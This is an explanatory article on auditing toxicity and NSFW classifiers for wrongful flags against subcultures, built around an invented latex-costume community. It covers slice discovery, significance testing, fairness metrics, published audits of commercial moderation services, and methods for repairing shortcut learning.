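In the UNMASK pipeline, Ravuru and Srivastava express each pattern as code, so anyone can run the same rule on new posts and get the same answer. A language model that judges whether a post fits a description may be less consistent. The pipeline also doesn't start by looking for clusters of errors.

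### From a cluster to a tested finding

Suppose auditors of the invented platform collect 102,000 posts that careful readers have judged harmless, including extra posts from small hobby groups. The classifier flags 2,240 of them, or 2.2%. The auditors embed the posts and fit Domino's mixture model with γ at 1, so that flagged and unflagged posts on the same subject stay together. They use 100 clusters because each of 25 clusters would average 4,080 posts, which could easily mix a small group's posts with many others.

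One cluster consists of 800 posts about latex costumes, and the classifier flags 200 of them (25%). The cluster makes up 0.8% of the posts but accounts for 8.9% of the false positives. The problem is almost invisible in the overall false positive rate, which would still be 2.0% without the cluster. Reading 100 random false positives would also have been enough to notice the problem here, because about nine of them would be about latex costumes.

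Another cluster has 60 posts about model railways, and the classifier flagged five of them (8.3%). At the average rate, a group of 60 would have five or more false positives about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence against chance because the auditors examined 100 clusters, so they should expect about one result this unusual even if the classifier's false positive rate is the same for every subject.

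Chung and colleagues give the general formula. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *m* tests is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 34% for eight independent tests and 99.4% for 100. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

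The auditors therefore use the 100 clusters only to choose what to test. They write descriptions of the ten clusters with the highest rates and collect 200 new harmless posts that fit each description. Whoever selects the posts doesn't see the classifier's scores, because they might unintentionally favor flagged posts. With ten tests on new data, a result counts only if it would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time.

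| Invented cluster | Flagged in the search | Flagged among new posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latex costumes | 200 of 800 (25%) | 46 of 200 (23%) |
| Model railways | 5 of 60 (8.3%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |

At the average rate, about four of every 200 new posts would be false positives. The result for railways is close to that, so the cluster was probably a fluke. The result for latex costumes would almost never happen by chance. Its false positive rate is slightly lower in the new posts than in the original search. Such drops are common because auditors pick clusters for their high error rates, which are partly due to chance.

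A difference can pass such a test and still be too small to matter, so Slice Finder also requires a minimum effect size:

φ = √2 × (ψ_S − ψ_rest) / √(σ²_S + σ²_rest)

Here ψ is the average loss in the slice or in the rest of the data, and σ² is the variance of the losses. If a false positive counts as a loss of 1 and a correct decision as 0, the original latex cluster has an effect size of 0.71 and the railway cluster 0.28. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

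The Bonferroni correction needs the number of tests in advance and becomes very strict when there are many. Slice Finder may test thousands of slices, and the total isn't known beforehand, so Chung and colleagues used α-investing. This method starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it whenever a test finds a significant result.

### Do slices lead people to the right conclusion?

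*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who look at a slice correctly identify where a model fails. The model detected objects in photographs, and the slices contained pictures of five kinds of object, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. Of the 60 slices, Domino produced 20, another clustering method called PlaneSpot produced 20, and the other 20 were random samples of the model's errors.

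Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 slices, with 20 photographs per slice. For each slice, they described the group they thought the model did badly on and marked the photographs that fitted their description. Three students saw each slice, and together the students wrote 180 descriptions.

The researchers then looked for other photographs matching each description, and found enough to check 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy for that kind of object in general.

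| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photographs fitting the description (of 20) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

Descriptions that fitted most of a slice were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods are designed to select errors. A slice can contain the few errors from a group that the model usually handles well. On the invented platform, a slice of 20 wrongly flagged posts about weddings would suggest that the classifier handles wedding posts badly, even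 if it had correctly passed 5,000 others.

People also interpreted the same slice differently. For 75% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, at least one of the three students described a different group from the others, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. All three recognised one slice as broccoli on pizza, but few communities are that easy to recognise. An outsider might describe the latex cluster as "sexual clothing", while a member would see questions about sewing and repairs. Showing each slice to several people, including members of likely communities, would reveal these differences before anyone settles on a description.

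The study was small and used everyday photographs, so its percentages may not carry over to text, but its main lesson should, because text methods also select for errors. DISCERN's check that a description fits the cluster doesn't replace measuring the error rate on new posts.

### What the search can miss

Slice discovery depends on correct labels. If the readers on the invented platform had thought that latex was always sexual, they might have labelled the 200 flagged costume posts as harmful. The auditors would then have seen 600 harmless posts about latex costumes, with no false positives among them. This is a realistic risk because annotators from outside a community often misjudge its language. Wrong labels can also create false slices, because a classifier that classifies a mislabelled post correctly appears to have made an error.

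Small communities may not form a cluster. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small groups, even those clearly separate from the rest. Using more clusters helped but also produced spurious ones that had to be filtered out. Spotlight can also miss small groups because d'Eon and colleagues set its minimum region size at 5% of the data for text. On the invented platform, that is 5,100 posts. A region of that size containing the whole latex cluster would have a false positive rate of only about 5.6% if its other posts were typical. If the auditors can already name a small community, it is better to collect its posts and measure the error rate directly.

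The embedding can also contain the association that the auditors are looking for. Embedding models learn from web text too, and one might place posts about latex costumes near posts about sex education. The auditors would then see a mixed cluster of harmless posts on "adult topics" and might accept its high false positive rate as understandable caution. A language model with the same association could give the cluster that name, and so could a second model. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on web data may make errors affecting some groups harder to find. Repeating the search with a different embedding model, or with the classifier's own last layer, partly checks for this problem.

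Even a confirmed slice doesn't show which word causes the errors. The costume posts also mention talc, zips and catsuits, so the auditors would still need counterfactual substitution to find it.

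## Comparing error rates between communities

Auditors can test a classifier on a known community by comparing the false positive rate for that community's posts with the rate for everyone else's. The usual measures come from research on fairness towards religious, ethnic and other groups that face discrimination, but they can be calculated in the same way for a fandom. One common standard, equality of opportunity, means that a toxicity filter should be no more likely to remove safe comments from one group than from another, as Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) explains.

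Suppose the invented platform has forums for people who wear latex, and 2,000 of the 102,000 harmless posts come from them. The classifier flags 240 of these 2,000 posts (12%), compared with 2,000 of the other 100,000 (2%). For a rate *p* measured on *n* posts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate for the community is probably between 10.6% and 13.4%. With only 50 posts, the margin would be about 9 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 21%.

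Smaller gaps are even harder to establish. Three flags in 50 posts is 6%, three times the platform's average, but a group with an average rate would get at least three flags about 8% of the time. TensorFlow's *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (2020) describes this problem in a classifier with higher false positive rates for some religious groups, where some groups had so few examples that the differences were uncertain. The formula also assumes that the posts are independent, so the real margin of error is wider if a few members wrote most of them.

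Most of the flagged posts behind the 12% average concern one subject. Of the 2,000 posts, 800 belong to the cluster about latex costumes, and the classifier flags 200 of those. It flags 40 of the other 1,200, or 3.3%, which is still slightly above the platform's average. A team that saw only the 12% might raise the threshold for all of these forums, which would let through more harmful posts in discussions where the classifier already works fairly well.

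### Adding up the gaps

A platform with many communities may want a single number for all of them. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, proposed adding up the gaps:

False positive equality difference = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

False negative equality difference = Σ_t |FNR − FNR_t|

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, and FPR_t is the rate on texts containing the term *t*. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of harmful texts that the classifier misses. The first sum shows whether some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others. The second can show whether harmful texts are missed more often in some groups, which the first would not detect. For example, a classifier that treats question marks as a sign of safety might rarely flag a forum where people mostly ask questions, but miss many of the threats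 posted there.

Dixon and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting about 50 identity terms into templates. When they added 4,620 harmless examples to the training data, containing the terms that appeared most disproportionately in toxic comments, the false positive difference fell from 74.13 to 52.94 and the false negative difference from 36.73 to 30.73. Adding the same number of random examples instead raised both figures slightly, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data.

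The size of these totals is hard to interpret. No single gap can exceed 1, so one model's total over about 50 terms can't reach 74. The researchers trained each model ten times and may have added up the gaps from all ten runs. The relative fall of 29% is easier to interpret.

The sum also grows as a platform adds communities to the list, even if the classifier stays the same. Dividing by the number of communities fixes that, but the average still doesn't show whether the differences come from one community or many. One community 10 points above the overall rate contributes as much as 20 communities that are each half a point away from it. Auditors should therefore publish each community's rate along with any total.

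### Comparing scores without a threshold

The equality differences depend on the threshold, so a gap at 0.5 may disappear at 0.8. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) instead compares how classifiers rank texts. It starts from AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

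They calculated it for three combinations of texts. The "subgroup" is the community being tested, the "background" is everyone else, and "positive" means harmful.

| Measure | Harmful texts from | Harmless texts from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The community | The community | The classifier confuses the two kinds of text within the community |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Everyone else | The community | Harmless community texts score too high |
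| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The community | Everyone else | Harmful community texts score too low |

Twelve posts from the invented platform are enough to show the difference:

| Invented scores | Harmless posts | Harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Latex forums | 0.45, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Other forums | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |

Within the latex forums, every harmful post outscores every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. But the harmful posts from other forums outscore the latex forums' harmless posts in only six of the nine pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag two of the three harmless latex posts and none of the other harmless posts. Raising the threshold to 0.77 would clear both but miss two of the three harmful posts from other forums.

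At a threshold of 0.77, neither group has any false positives, so the false positive equality difference is zero. The BPSN AUC is still 0.67, because moving the threshold doesn't change the scores. An auditor who looked only at the subgroup AUC would miss the problem at any threshold.

Borkan and colleagues simulated several faults to see which measures would detect them:

| Simulated fault in the group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
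|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Harmful and harmless texts mixed up | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| More spread out, but still separate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A slight upward shift in scores barely changes the AUCs. But if the platform's threshold lies in the affected range, the shift can cause many wrong flags, which will appear in the false positive difference. The AUCs also don't measure how many posts a platform is wrongly removing, so it needs the error rates at its own threshold too.

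Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of Perspective, using Dixon and colleagues' template sentences. In the first version, the word "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence containing the word got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. The BPSN AUC was 0.91 in a later version, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples. The researchers found lower values and more variation between groups on real comments than on the templates, so templates can make a classifier look fairer than it is.

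### Deciding which posts belong to the community

Auditors can define a community by the words in a post, the forum it appeared in, or the person who wrote it. Each choice gives a different false positive rate. On the invented platform, with the same classifier and threshold, the rates are as follows:

| Invented definition | Harmless posts | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts containing "latex" | 1,200 | 204 | 17% |
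| Posts in the latex forums | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
| Posts anywhere by members of those forums | 8,000 | 360 | 4.5% |

Searching for a word is the easiest way to select posts. Dixon and colleagues used it because information about authors is often unavailable. It gives the highest error rate here because it selects posts containing the word that causes many of the errors. But 500 of the 1,200 posts come from other forums and are about things like gloves and wall paint. The classifier flags only 14 of them, so including them understates the problem.

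Human readers can find posts that a word search would miss. Borkan and colleagues asked crowd workers to label the identities mentioned in 450,000 comments, and the workers recognised phrases such as "same-sex marriage". The method would work for a subculture too, but outsiders might not recognise its vocabulary.

When researchers define a community by its forum, the sample includes visitors' posts and posts that contain none of the community's special vocabulary, but leaves out what members write elsewhere. The resulting error rate is useful to a moderator who wants to know how well the classifier works on that forum.

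The definition by author comes closest to measuring the burden on people. Members of the latex forums wrote 6,000 of their 8,000 posts elsewhere, mostly on unrelated subjects, and the classifier flags 2% of those, so the rate for all their posts is 4.5%. This low rate doesn't mean that members can discuss their hobby freely, because the classifier still flags a quarter of their costume posts.

Defining a community by its authors also requires a list of members, which could expose people if it leaked. Someone may post in a latex forum under a pseudonym that their employer doesn't know. In their paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues warn that using details about senders and their conversations, and publishing annotators' demographics, would increase the personal data held about people whom exposure could harm most. They released their own archive with only record identifiers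 and scores, leaving out the texts.

A platform can reduce the privacy risk by counting flags by forum and publishing only totals. If it needs a rate by author, it can ask volunteers or calculate the rate internally and then delete the list of authors. A published rate for a forum with five active members may reveal something about each of them. Rates for such small groups also have the widest margins of error, so withholding them removes little reliable information.

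### Subcultures are not protected classes

Someone could object that treating costume fans like a persecuted minority trivialises discrimination. Discrimination law covers grounds such as race, religion and sex but generally not a taste for latex costumes, and people can give up a hobby more easily than a religion. There are also so many subcultures that any classifier will treat some worse than others.

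The objection is right about the law and about priorities, but a false positive is an error under the platform's own rules, whoever wrote the post, and measuring it doesn't imply any legal right. Dixon and colleagues' definition of bias works for any chosen set of terms. In one of their examples, a classifier ranks toxic and harmless comments equally well within each of three sets, containing the words "tall", "average" and "short". But it gives higher scores to all the comments containing "short", which is a fault whether or not short people are a protected class.

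Dixon and colleagues also distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in how people use it. If a website removes comments with high scores, a bias against the word "gay" makes it harder to discuss gay people. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments with the word may appear sooner than others. A platform might use this distinction to set priorities among subcultures, first examining communities whose posts it removes automatically, then those where flags only delay publication.

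Subcultures can also overlap with protected groups. Drag slang, for example, is the vocabulary of a performance scene, but many of the people who use it are queer.

### An audit of five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) compared error rates for eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used four datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long online comments, and HateXplain contains shorter ones with explicit hate speech. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes, and ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences with implied hatred. The table shows the share of harmless texts that each service flagged.

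| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

The choice of dataset mattered as much as the choice of service. Perspective's rate ranged from 1.2% to 42.3% across datasets. Its rate was low on ToxiGen, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences there. On Civil Comments, Google's service had a high rate but missed only 1.8% of the hateful comments.

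Google's results were worse for particular groups. Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, only half of which were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

The researchers also tested whether the names of groups raised the scores. They paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian", and swapped them in 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 sentences from HateXplain. They then subtracted each sentence's score with the marginalised group's term from its score with the dominant group's term. A negative result means that the sentence scored higher with the marginalised group's term.

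LGBTQIA+ terms had the strongest negative results for every service and in both sets of sentences. Particular words can account for most of the effect within a group. The average was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". The effects for women and Black people were small, and terms for Latinx people usually scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

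The two kinds of test sometimes gave different results. Google's service had done poorly at ranking texts about Muslims, but swapping pairs of words such as "Muslim" and "Christian" had a smaller effect than the researchers expected. They suggest that other words in those texts may have caused the errors.

Parts of the audit are already out of date. Perspective is about to close, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another service. Microsoft had already deprecated Azure Content Moderator when the audit began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027 in favour of Azure AI Content Safety. At least two of the other services still operate. OpenAI now offers a newer model, omni-moderation-latest. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* lists three Comprehend features that are closed to new customers, and toxicity detection isn't one of them.

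A service can also change while keeping the same name. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues, who recount this in their paper on the closure, add that OpenAI could likewise replace the model behind the name omni-moderation-latest.

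Chance and Chang's 2026 audit of reclaimed slurs tested OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, but it measured agreement with community members rather than differences in false positive rates. The 2025 figures are therefore good evidence of a widespread fault in 2024, but anyone choosing a service now would need to run the test again.

### Image filters and pictures of women

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three filters that researchers had used to clean image datasets or screen generated pictures. NSFW-CNN is a conventional image classifier. CLIP-classifier adds a small trained network to CLIP, and CLIP-distance uses CLIP to measure how close an image is to 17 undisclosed NSFW concepts.

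The test images came from two general collections, Google Conceptual Captions and MSCOCO, and the researchers treated all of them as safe. Earlier annotators had recorded whether the people in each picture looked like women or men. The table shows the false positive rates.

| Filter | Captions: women | Captions: men | MSCOCO: women | MSCOCO: men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
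| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

In the first collection, CLIP-classifier flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men. It flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for the camera.

Maps of the image regions that influenced the scores often highlighted women's faces. In one picture, CLIP-classifier reacted to a woman's face even though the man next to her was showing much more skin. CLIP-distance also reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, apparently because of their shapes.

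Leu and colleagues didn't measure how many sexual images the filters missed, partly because of ethical concerns about collecting such images. A filter that flags very little would therefore look good in this test. They also didn't check every picture, and the Captions collection, which came from the web with fewer controls than MSCOCO, may contain more suggestive images. That could explain some of the higher rates on Captions. But CLIP-classifier also shows a large gap on MSCOCO, so these images probably don't explain all of its bias.

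The results matter for subcultures because communities differ in who appears in their pictures. If women appeared in 90% of the photos on one costume forum and 10% on another, a filter with CLIP-classifier's rates from the Captions collection would wrongly flag about 17% of the first forum's photos and 2% of the second's, even if it had learned nothing about costumes. An auditor could easily mistake this difference for a learned association with costumes.

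### Why a gap doesn't prove a shortcut

A classifier's error rates can differ between communities for reasons other than a shortcut based on their vocabulary, such as the mix of people in their pictures or the difficulty of their posts. *Lost in Moderation* notes that comparing error rates between groups assumes their texts come from similar distributions. If one group's texts include more borderline cases, a classifier will make more mistakes on them even if it ignores the group's name. For example, a horror forum probably has more stories that nearly break a rule on violence than a gardening forum does.

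The labels may also be wrong. In *Lost in Moderation*, two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives and judged 13% of Perspective's, 10% of OpenAI's and 2% to 3% of the other services' to be hateful after all. Suppose annotators overlook 50 harmful posts among 1,000 that they label harmless, and the classifier catches 45 of them. Those 45 correct flags add 4.5 points to its measured false positive rate. If annotators overlook harmful posts more often in one community than in another, the labels alone create a gap between the communities' measured rates.

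Communities can also differ in how much of their content is harmful. Of the 1.8 million real comments in Borkan and colleagues' dataset, 8% were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. If a classifier's scores are calibrated, a community with a larger share of harmful posts will usually have a higher false positive rate. This isn't automatic, because the false positive rate is calculated only from harmless posts.

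Scores are calibrated if they match the true probability of harm. For instance, 80% of posts with a score of 0.8 should be harmful, and this should hold in each community. Suppose a calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores 10,000 posts from each of two invented communities and gives every post either 0.8 or 0.01.

| Invented calibrated classifier | Community A | Community B |
|---|---:|---:|
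| Posts scored 0.8 (flagged) | 1,000 | 100 |
| of these, harmful | 800 | 80 |
| Posts scored 0.01 (not flagged) | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| of these, harmful | 90 | 99 |
| True rate of harm | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 55% |

A given score corresponds to the same probability of harm in both communities, and 80% of the flags are correct in each, but the false positive rate is about ten times as high in community A. To equalise the error rates, the operator would have to change some scores in one community, which would generally break the calibration, or use different thresholds, which would mean treating posts with the same score differently. When the true rates of harm differ, a classifier can't have both equal calibration and equal error rates, except in special cases such as when it makes no mistakes.

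Many researchers see a trade-off between two kinds of fairness, calibration and equal false positive rates. The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and points out that the trade-off assumes both measures capture something important. His objection is a good reason not to force the rates to be equal. But comparing them can still show that something needs investigating. The false positive rate is the probability that the platform removes a post that broke no rule, which matters to users, who can't see whether the classifier is calibrated when their posts are removed.

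Auditors can check whether a higher rate of harm explains the gap by comparing the share of flags that are correct. Suppose the invented platform also has 40 harmful posts about latex costumes, and the classifier catches all of them. It also flags 200 of the 800 harmless ones, so 40 of its 240 flags, or 17%, are correct. Outside the latex forums, the classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful posts and has 2,000 false positives, so 31% of its flags are correct.

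The classifier must be overestimating the harm in costume posts, because a flag on one is only about half as reliable as a flag on a post outside the latex forums. Costume posts are almost five times as likely to be harmful (4.8% compared with 1.0%), but if that explained the extra flags, a flag on a costume post would be at least as reliable as one elsewhere.

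## What repairs achieve and what they cost

If a classifier overestimates the harm in costume posts, its operator can change the training data, train the model differently, or keep the model and change how the platform uses the scores.

### Examples that keep the word and change the intent

Contrastive examples put the same words under both the harmful and harmless labels. For each harmful post that mentions latex, the operator adds a harmless one, such as a question about storing a latex dress. If the word appears equally often under both labels, the classifier has to use the rest of the post to tell harmful from harmless.

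The invented platform's scraped training set has 400 harmful posts with "latex" and 20 harmless ones, so adding 380 harmless posts with the word would even the numbers. In the naive Bayes model, the word would then stop affecting the score, and the score for the question about storing a latex dress would drop from 73% to 12%.

Markov and colleagues tried this at OpenAI after an early version of their model classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with groups of people to make hateful examples, and with objects such as a black blanket to make harmless ones. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones raised the hate category's average precision from 0.417 to 0.551 on text from OpenAI's own services.

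The score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's services then raised the hate score to 0.843, a much bigger gain than the synthetic examples had brought, though these texts had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test. Performance got worse when the team added a large amount of synthetic data without checking its labels.

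Average precision covers all kinds of text, so these figures don't show how many harmless posts about particular groups the model stopped flagging. The repair was also incomplete. Markov and colleagues warn that the word "gay" may still raise the hate score and "her" may still raise the sexual score.

*HaloGuard 1.0*, a July 2026 report from the company Astroware, applies the idea on a larger scale. The company listed 2,416 narrow kinds of harm and had language models write harmful prompts for each, along with harmless twins on the same topic. For example, a prompt about setting a fire might mention an accelerant, and its twin might ask how forensic scientists detect accelerants. The pool from which Astroware built its training data contains 155,769 twins.

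The smaller of the two finished guard models wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven benchmarks. Its average F1 was higher than that of the other open guard models in the comparison. But Astroware didn't train a version without the twins, so we can't tell how much the twins contributed to these results. The model was also built on a newer base model than some competitors and trained on over a million other examples.

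*DeShortcut-Align* uses a similar method for a model that answers questions itself, but uses the model's behaviour to choose the vocabulary. The researchers hide one word of a harmful request at a time and measure how much this changes the probability of a refusal. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request containing the most influential words. This could find community vocabulary that no one had listed, if the words appear in the harmful requests. The paper reports a large drop in wrongful refusals, but the new examples may not account for all of it, because the researchers also trained the model to ignore formatting.

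### Changing the wrong part of a sentence

Contrastive examples can increase false positives if the edit changes the wrong word. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with and without examples that people had minimally edited to reverse the label. They tested both versions on posts that mention women, minorities or other groups, and on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences.

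| Test | False positives, without → with edited examples | Missed harm, without → with edited examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hate, real tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism, real tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

The edited examples helped the classifier catch more harm in all four tests, but false positives rose in three. Sen and colleagues attribute this to edits that changed the gender or identity word itself. If replacing "women" makes a sexist sentence harmless, the classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of sexism. On HateCheck, training on this kind of edit produced the most false positives.

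The exception supports this explanation. Most edits in the hate speech data changed emotional words, and the classifier trained on them learned to allow sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". An operator repairing the latex shortcut should therefore keep "latex" and change the rest of the request. Turning a harmful post into a harmless one by replacing "latex" with "cotton" would strengthen the shortcut.

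Twins can also introduce a shortcut based on script rather than vocabulary. At first, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The company then translated the harmless twins as well, but this only partly solved the problem. The smaller released model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages.

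### Giving rare groups more weight

If an operator can't collect many new examples, it can make the existing ones count for more. Group reweighting divides the training data by label and by whether the suspect word is present, then gives every group the same total weight:

w_g = N / (G × n_g)

N is the number of training examples, G is the number of groups, and n_g is the number of examples in group *g*.

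| Invented group | Posts | Weight of each post |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful, with "latex" | 400 | 12.5 |
| Harmful, without "latex" | 9,600 | 0.52 |
| Harmless, with "latex" | 20 | 250 |
| Harmless, without "latex" | 9,980 | 0.50 |

After reweighting, the word no longer predicts the label, because harmful and harmless posts containing it have the same total weight. But the result depends heavily on 20 posts. If one of them is mislabelled, it counts as much as 500 ordinary harmless posts, and a large network could memorise all 20 without learning what they have in common.

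Retraining only the last layer of a neural classifier reduces the risk of memorising training examples. The earlier layers turn a text into a list of numbers, and the last layer weighs those numbers to produce a score. The method keeps the earlier layers unchanged and fits a new last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already distinguish an advertisement from a washing tip, but that the last layer gives the word "latex" too much weight.

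Ravuru and Srivastava used this method on BERT after UNMASK had confirmed which patterns the classifier relied on. For each pattern, they formed four groups (toxic or not, with or without the pattern) and pooled the same number of comments from each. To test whether UNMASK's patterns worked better than simpler lists, they repeated the repair with groups based on those lists.

| BERT on CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
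|---|---:|---:|
| No repair | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Last layer retrained, top ten words by PMI | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Last layer retrained, PMI words that passed statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Last layer retrained, UNMASK's patterns | 71.8% | 91.0% |

UNMASK's result is similar to the 70.1% an earlier study achieved with hand-labelled groups. RoBERTa improved even more, from 55.7% to 72.1%. But UNMASK also raised BERT's overall error rate from 7.4% to 9.0%, or about 16 more errors per 1,000 comments.

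The gain in worst-group accuracy mainly shows that BERT could catch more abuse in its weakest group, not that false positives fell. Before the repair, that group was toxic comments that mention Christians. BERT's accuracy on them was 59.0%, so it missed about 41%. The retrained version probably catches more toxic comments overall, because half the examples used for retraining were toxic, while most news-site comments are not. If so, its extra errors must be harmless comments that it now flags.

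### Fewer false positives, more missed abuse

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested product of experts, which trains the full classifier alongside a simple model that uses only the suspect patterns, and combines their predictions. When the simple model already gives the right answer, the full classifier gains little by learning the same pattern. Developers discard the simple model after training.

Using UNMASK's patterns instead of the simpler lists made this method more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, by up to 6.1 percentage points, but less accurate on toxic ones, by up to 5.9 points. UNMASK's patterns include many identity words, so the method weakened the link between those words and toxicity more than it did with the simpler lists. As a result, the classifier is less likely to wrongly flag people who mention their religion or sexuality, but also less likely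 to flag abuse that uses the same words against them.

After the repair, BERT caught 67.3% of the toxic comments about Christians, up from 59.0%. Its average accuracy over the 16 groups barely changed, from 77.7% to 77.6%, but accuracy varied less between groups, so the repair mostly redistributed the errors.

No method was best in every test. On the task of judging how two sentences relate, retraining BERT's last layer lowered worst-group accuracy from 62% to 38%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer couldn't separate out the misleading patterns because they were spread over three labels.

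### Earlier attempts at automatic repair

Researchers had found similar trade-offs in older models. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried several repairs on a RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets. One resembled product of experts and used a simple model that counted swear words, slurs and identity words. Another trained the classifier only on the third of the tweets that had been hardest for it, on the theory that easy examples teach shortcuts.

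| Training | Accuracy | False positives, tweets with swear words | False positives, tweets with identity words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 64.7% | 10.2% |
| With a simple model of listed words | 90.4% | 44.6% | 11.2% |
| Hardest third only | 94.5% | 62.0% | 6.3% |

The first repair helped with swearing but not with identity words, and the second did the reverse. The measured loss of accuracy may be larger than the real one, because a repaired classifier is marked wrong when it correctly passes a tweet that was mislabelled as toxic. The test labels came from the same annotators as the training labels, and Zhou and colleagues found many mistakes in them, including a toxic label on a tweet in which someone was only annoyed with themselves.

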